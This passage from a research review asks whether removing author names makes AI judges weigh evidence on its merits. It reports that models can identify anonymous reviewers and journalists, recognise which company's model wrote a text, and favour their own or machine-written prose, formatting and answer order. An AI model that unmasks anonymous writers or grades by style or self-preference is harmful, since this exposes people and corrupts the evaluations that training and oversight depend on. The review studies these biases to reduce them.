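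No experiment in this section compared a model trained on blind grades with one trained on grades given to the same answers with names attached. The experiments show that names can change grades, but not how much this would affect a model trained on those grades. Song and colleagues' experiment with invented shops comes closer, because training taught their models to favour certain names. But their models received accurate rewards and could see the names during training, whereas a judge biased by names would give inaccurate rewards, and the model being trained might never see those names.

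## What a model relies on when the names are removed

After an author's name is deleted, a model may still infer who wrote the text from what remains, or judge it by surface cues such as polish or formatting instead of its content. The experiments in this section all changed what a model read, not how it was trained.

### Guessing the author

Human reviewers seldom identify the authors of anonymized papers, but they are usually right when they try. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to name an author of each paper if they thought they could. Between 10% and 26% of all reviews contained a correct name, but 72% to 85% of the reviews with a guess got at least one author right. At the conference where reviewers were asked to explain their guesses in the most detail, the most common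 clue was the paper's topic.

Language models can guess a paper's author well from less text. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two open models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, four of whom worked on similar subjects. The better model chose correctly 42% of the time, about twice the chance rate. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, were right 11% of the time, which is below chance, so something about the task may have misled them.

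The same model scored 69% when the four wrong candidates came from random fields, so it relied partly on topic. Gloire and Mitra attribute the rest to how researchers frame problems and say they excluded style, but an abstract still contains its authors' wording.

A model can also recognise the work itself. Before their experiment on prestige, Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from ten published papers, but GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them. The papers appeared after the model's training data ended, but preprints and press coverage had already linked the work to its authors. The researchers then altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone.

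The largest test, in *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), includes 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. The conference never published the reviews or said who wrote them, so no model could have memorised who wrote each one. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for more than half the reviews, without web access or samples of the reviewers' writing.

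| Who guessed, and from what text | Candidates given | Chance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, full papers | None | Near zero | 10–26% of reviews |
| Graduate researchers, title and abstract | 5, similar fields | 20% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, title and abstract | 5, similar fields | 20% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, title and abstract | 5, random fields | 20% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini, papers without names | None | Near zero | 6 of 10 |
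| Claude Fable 5.2, ICML reviews | None | Near zero | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2,000 of the ICML reviews | 3,672 | 0.03% | 76% |

Fable 5.2's success depended on how familiar the reviewer was to it. Desai and colleagues gave it only the reviewers' names and asked it to rate its familiarity with each from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people it had rated 0 and 76% of those by people it had rated 3, again without a list of candidates. Hiding a name therefore least protects people who have written a lot in public, who are also the most likely to have a reputation that could sway a reader.

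A shortlist may weaken this pattern, because the model doesn't have to recall an obscure name. In Gloire and Mitra's test, the model narrowed five candidates to about two. The remaining names included the right author 54% of the time for senior authors and 52% for junior ones, compared with 40% for two names picked at random.

A model that guesses an author wrongly could give a text the reputation of someone who had nothing to do with it. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words of her unpublished writing, without a list of candidates. When she tried messages by a friend who publishes little, it named two of the friend's friends, one of them Piper. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a model also identified a journalist from part of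 the journalist's 2019 book, although it could have read that book in training.

But a favourable judgement can also lead a reviewer to guess who wrote a paper. At one of the conferences Le Goues and colleagues studied, 7% of papers with no guesses were successful, compared with 22% of those with a correct guess and 25% of those with only wrong guesses. They suggest that reviewers more readily associated good work with researchers they knew.

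The models in these tests were asked to name an author. A model asked to grade a paper may not infer who wrote it, so these results show only that it could use the author's identity when grading.

### Recognising a model's writing

Models also recognise one another's writing. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and asked other models which company's model had written each one, without giving them a list of companies. Fable 5.2 was right 60% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice among the 11. It correctly identified 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but 35% of those from the other eight companies.

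Not every model could identify which company's model wrote a text. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 23% of the time, mostly by answering "OpenAI" or "Anthropic". Even the three best detectors attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. A judge that gives Claude extra credit for its reputation could therefore give Kimi K3 some of that credit in a blind test.

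Earlier tests of whether models recognise their own text gave mixed results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) had ten models choose the author of a text from a list of ten, where chance is 10%, and found no consistent self-recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises other work in which some models clearly beat chance. It also describes a test in which models were asked to pick out their own answer and chose the one they thought was best.

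A model can react differently to its own writing even when nobody asks who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that chat models were less uncertain about the next word after reading text they had generated than after reading text from other models, even when all the models were told to write as pirates or scientists. Removing a "self" label therefore leaves a detectable difference between a model's own text and another model's, though lower uncertainty isn't the same as trust.

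### Relevance, polish and machine-written style

A model that doesn't know the source of a text may still judge it by its surface features. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web paragraphs that gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They left out the web addresses and told the models to use only the text. A paragraph's win rate was the share of comparisons in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

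The researchers then edited paragraphs and measured the change in win rate. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral helped no more than the control, and sometimes hurt. A confident tone didn't help either. But a paragraph won substantially more often when it began with a statement that it was about the question.

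It is reasonable for a model to look for relevance, since an irrelevant paragraph can't answer a question. But an opening sentence that announces the topic adds no evidence. It is harder to criticise the models for ignoring the references, because a language model had added them and they may not have supported anything. These models are from 2023, so newer ones may rank the cues differently.

Later work found that style does matter, particularly when a model judges writing or chooses between two descriptions of the same thing:

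- **Fluency:** Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text that a language model finds predictable, whoever wrote it.
- **Formatting:** In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The comparison used only 30 pairs of texts.
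- **Order:** Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which models saw each pair of texts in both orders. In the median test, 40% of choices depended on which text came first or second.

That experiment comes from *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), which *PNAS* published in 2025. For each product, research paper or film, models chose between an option described by a person and the same option described by a language model. The language model wrote its product descriptions from a list of features taken from the human ones. Żatuchin's reanalysis shows that the five models chose the product with GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. People chose the product with GPT-4's description 36% of the time.

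Length doesn't explain the whole preference. GPT models at first wrote abstracts for research papers that were two to three times as long as the human ones, so Laurito and colleagues told the models to match the human length. Most of the models still preferred GPT-4's abstracts. But so did the research assistants who provided the human comparison, which suggests that GPT-4's abstracts may have been better. Laurito and colleagues also point out that an abstract's style can be fair evidence about the style of the paper.

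The models in this experiment didn't clearly favour their own writing. Żatuchin estimates that a model chose its own text 1.9 points more often than the text's general appeal and the model's general taste would predict, but the margin of error includes zero. The result fits *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), in which models preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, even when a much smaller model had written the machine summaries. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should bear this in mind.

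AI judges don't always prefer machine-written text. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), an AI judge of search results showed no strong preference for documents that a language model had rewritten. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that people also tended to favour machine text when they couldn't tell which was which, though they liked human and machine text about equally overall.

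### A three-step test

Asking a model why it believed something won't reliably reveal which cue it used. Wan and colleagues found little relation between how convincing models rated a paragraph and whether they gave its answer. Piper found that the models' reasons for naming her as the author were often nonsense. Desai and colleagues found that 96% of the checkable factual claims in such explanations were true, but a true claim about an author may not be what led the model to the name.

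It is better to change one thing at a time and see what moves the answer. Suppose a model reads this invented passage, labelled "National Transport Laboratory":

> We resurfaced 40 streets with rubberised asphalt and left 40 similar streets alone. After a year, traffic noise had fallen by 4 decibels on the resurfaced streets and had not changed on the others.

The model then gives the probability that rubberised asphalt reduces traffic noise. The test has three steps, and each keeps the earlier changes:

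1. **Remove the label.** The passage stays the same, but the laboratory's name disappears.
2. **Rewrite the style.** "So we redid 40 streets with that rubbery asphalt and left 40 similar ones as they were. A year on, traffic noise was down 4 decibels on the redone streets, no change on the rest."
3. **Alter the evidence.** The ending becomes "and down 4 decibels on the rest too". The passage looks almost the same, but it no longer gives any reason to think that the asphalt made a difference.

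Percentages are awkward for comparing the steps, because a fall from 90% to 80% takes more evidence than a fall from 55% to 45%. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures the effect of each piece of evidence by the change in the logarithm of the odds, which also works here:

**shift = ln(odds after the change) − ln(odds before the change)**

On this scale, the fall from 90% to 80% is twice as large as the fall from 55% to 45%. Here are made-up results for three models, with the shift at each step in brackets:

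| | Original | Label removed | Style rewritten | Evidence altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% (−1.79) | 57% (−0.12) | 52% (−0.20) |
| Model B | 90% | 88% (−0.20) | 60% (−1.59) | 55% (−0.20) |
| Model C | 90% | 88% (−0.20) | 87% (−0.09) | 50% (−1.90) |

Model A relied mainly on the name, model B on the style and model C on the evidence. If the test had stopped after the first step, B and C would have looked equally good. Model A's response to the label was partly justified, because the reader must rely on the laboratory's claim that anyone measured the noise. But model A was wrong to hardly react when the evidence was removed.

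The test can also show whether removing a name makes a model give more weight to the content of the evidence. The researcher alters the evidence twice, once with the label in place and once without it. Suppose that altering it lowers another model's belief from 90% to 86% when the label is there, a shift of −0.38 in log-odds. If the same change lowers its belief from 60% to 30% without the label, the shift is −1.25, so the evidence counts about three times as much once the name is gone. If belief falls only from 60% to 51%, the shift is about the same as with the label, which means the model has lost a cue without giving the content any more weight.

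The test needs many passages, including some with weak evidence in polished prose, and several runs of each to allow for chance. It also needs a harmless control edit, such as adding "Thanks for reading!", because some models react to almost any change. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), for example, irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence on most measures. Someone also has to check that the new style preserves the facts. In the asphalt example, a rewrite that dropped the 40 untreated streets would change the evidence before the step meant to change it.

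### Rewriting everything in one style

If style reveals the source or acts as a shortcut, a developer could have a language model paraphrase every text into the same style before another model judges it. This hides some authors. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise their authors, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon who had written them, without listing any candidates. On unpublished peer reviews, the models' accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. But on research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%.

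Papers are harder to disguise because their content reveals who wrote them. In a separate test on 34 papers, Opus 5.5 saw only five topic keywords for each paper and was asked who worked on such problems. It named an author of 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, it named an author of 53%, and with the full text, when asked who wrote the paper, 76%. It had no list of candidates, so random guesses would almost never have been right. A paraphrase that preserves a paper's ideas also preserves much of the information that identifies its authors.

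Paraphrasing can also make a judge worse, but a small change in wording had the opposite effect in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer questions about long passages and then judge their own answers against other models' answers. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own and more likely to choose the right one.

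Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected a larger improvement, but the judge chose its own wrong answer more often than before. With no difference in style to rely on, it seems to have favoured the answer it already agreed with.

Besides trusting the source or the content, the judge can rely on what it already believes. In the Bayesian calculation, this belief is the judge's prior odds, and giving it some weight is reasonable. The habit looks worse in these cases than it is, because Mahbub and Feng selected only questions that the judge had answered wrongly. It would help on questions the judge had answered correctly.

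Rewriting both answers may work better than rewriting one in the judge's own style. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), in which putting both answers into the same style reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

Rewriting sources in a uniform style can also destroy evidence. If a careful author writes that a drug "may reduce" pain, a paraphrase could change this to "reduces". Rewriting would also remove the odd phrases that can show when one report was copied from another. Some clues to who wrote a text are also reasons to believe it. One reviewer in Desai and colleagues' data wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", which helped Fable 5.2 name the person but also showed what the reviewer was competent to judge.

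A review's references can also reveal who wrote it. Among 1,559 published reviews from scientific journals, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others, without being given a list of candidates. Deleting these citations would make reviewers harder to identify, but readers would also lose a way to check the reviewers' claims.

Style can sometimes indicate reliability. According to the models that identified the companies, Google's Gemini invented named sources and quotations in its news articles, while OpenAI's models pointed out gaps in the evidence. Readers would have good reason to trust articles with invented sources less. However, the models that wrote the articles received only a topic and a length, so they had to invent details or stay vague. They might behave differently when they have real facts to report.

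### When removing names is enough

Removing names is most likely to lead a model to base its trust on content when the text contains enough evidence to settle the question, the model can judge that evidence, and the text has no other cue the model could use in place of the name. Choi and colleagues' debates came close to meeting these conditions, because the agents were copies of one model and could read each other's reasoning.

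Blind grading is harder when the answers come from several companies' models, because a judge that can recognise Claude, Gemini and GPT from their writing is blind only if it doesn't use that ability. Short answers should help, since Desai and colleagues found that longer texts were easier to attribute. Questions with checkable answers should also help, because the judge can compare each answer with the facts instead of relying on how it sounds.

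Removing names is most likely to replace one shortcut with another when the reader can't check the claims. The name on a product description may be a poor guide to the product, but GPT-4's prose style is no better. Relying on style can even be worse than relying on names, because a source needs time to build a good track record and can lose it by being wrong, while anyone can have a language model polish a false claim in seconds.
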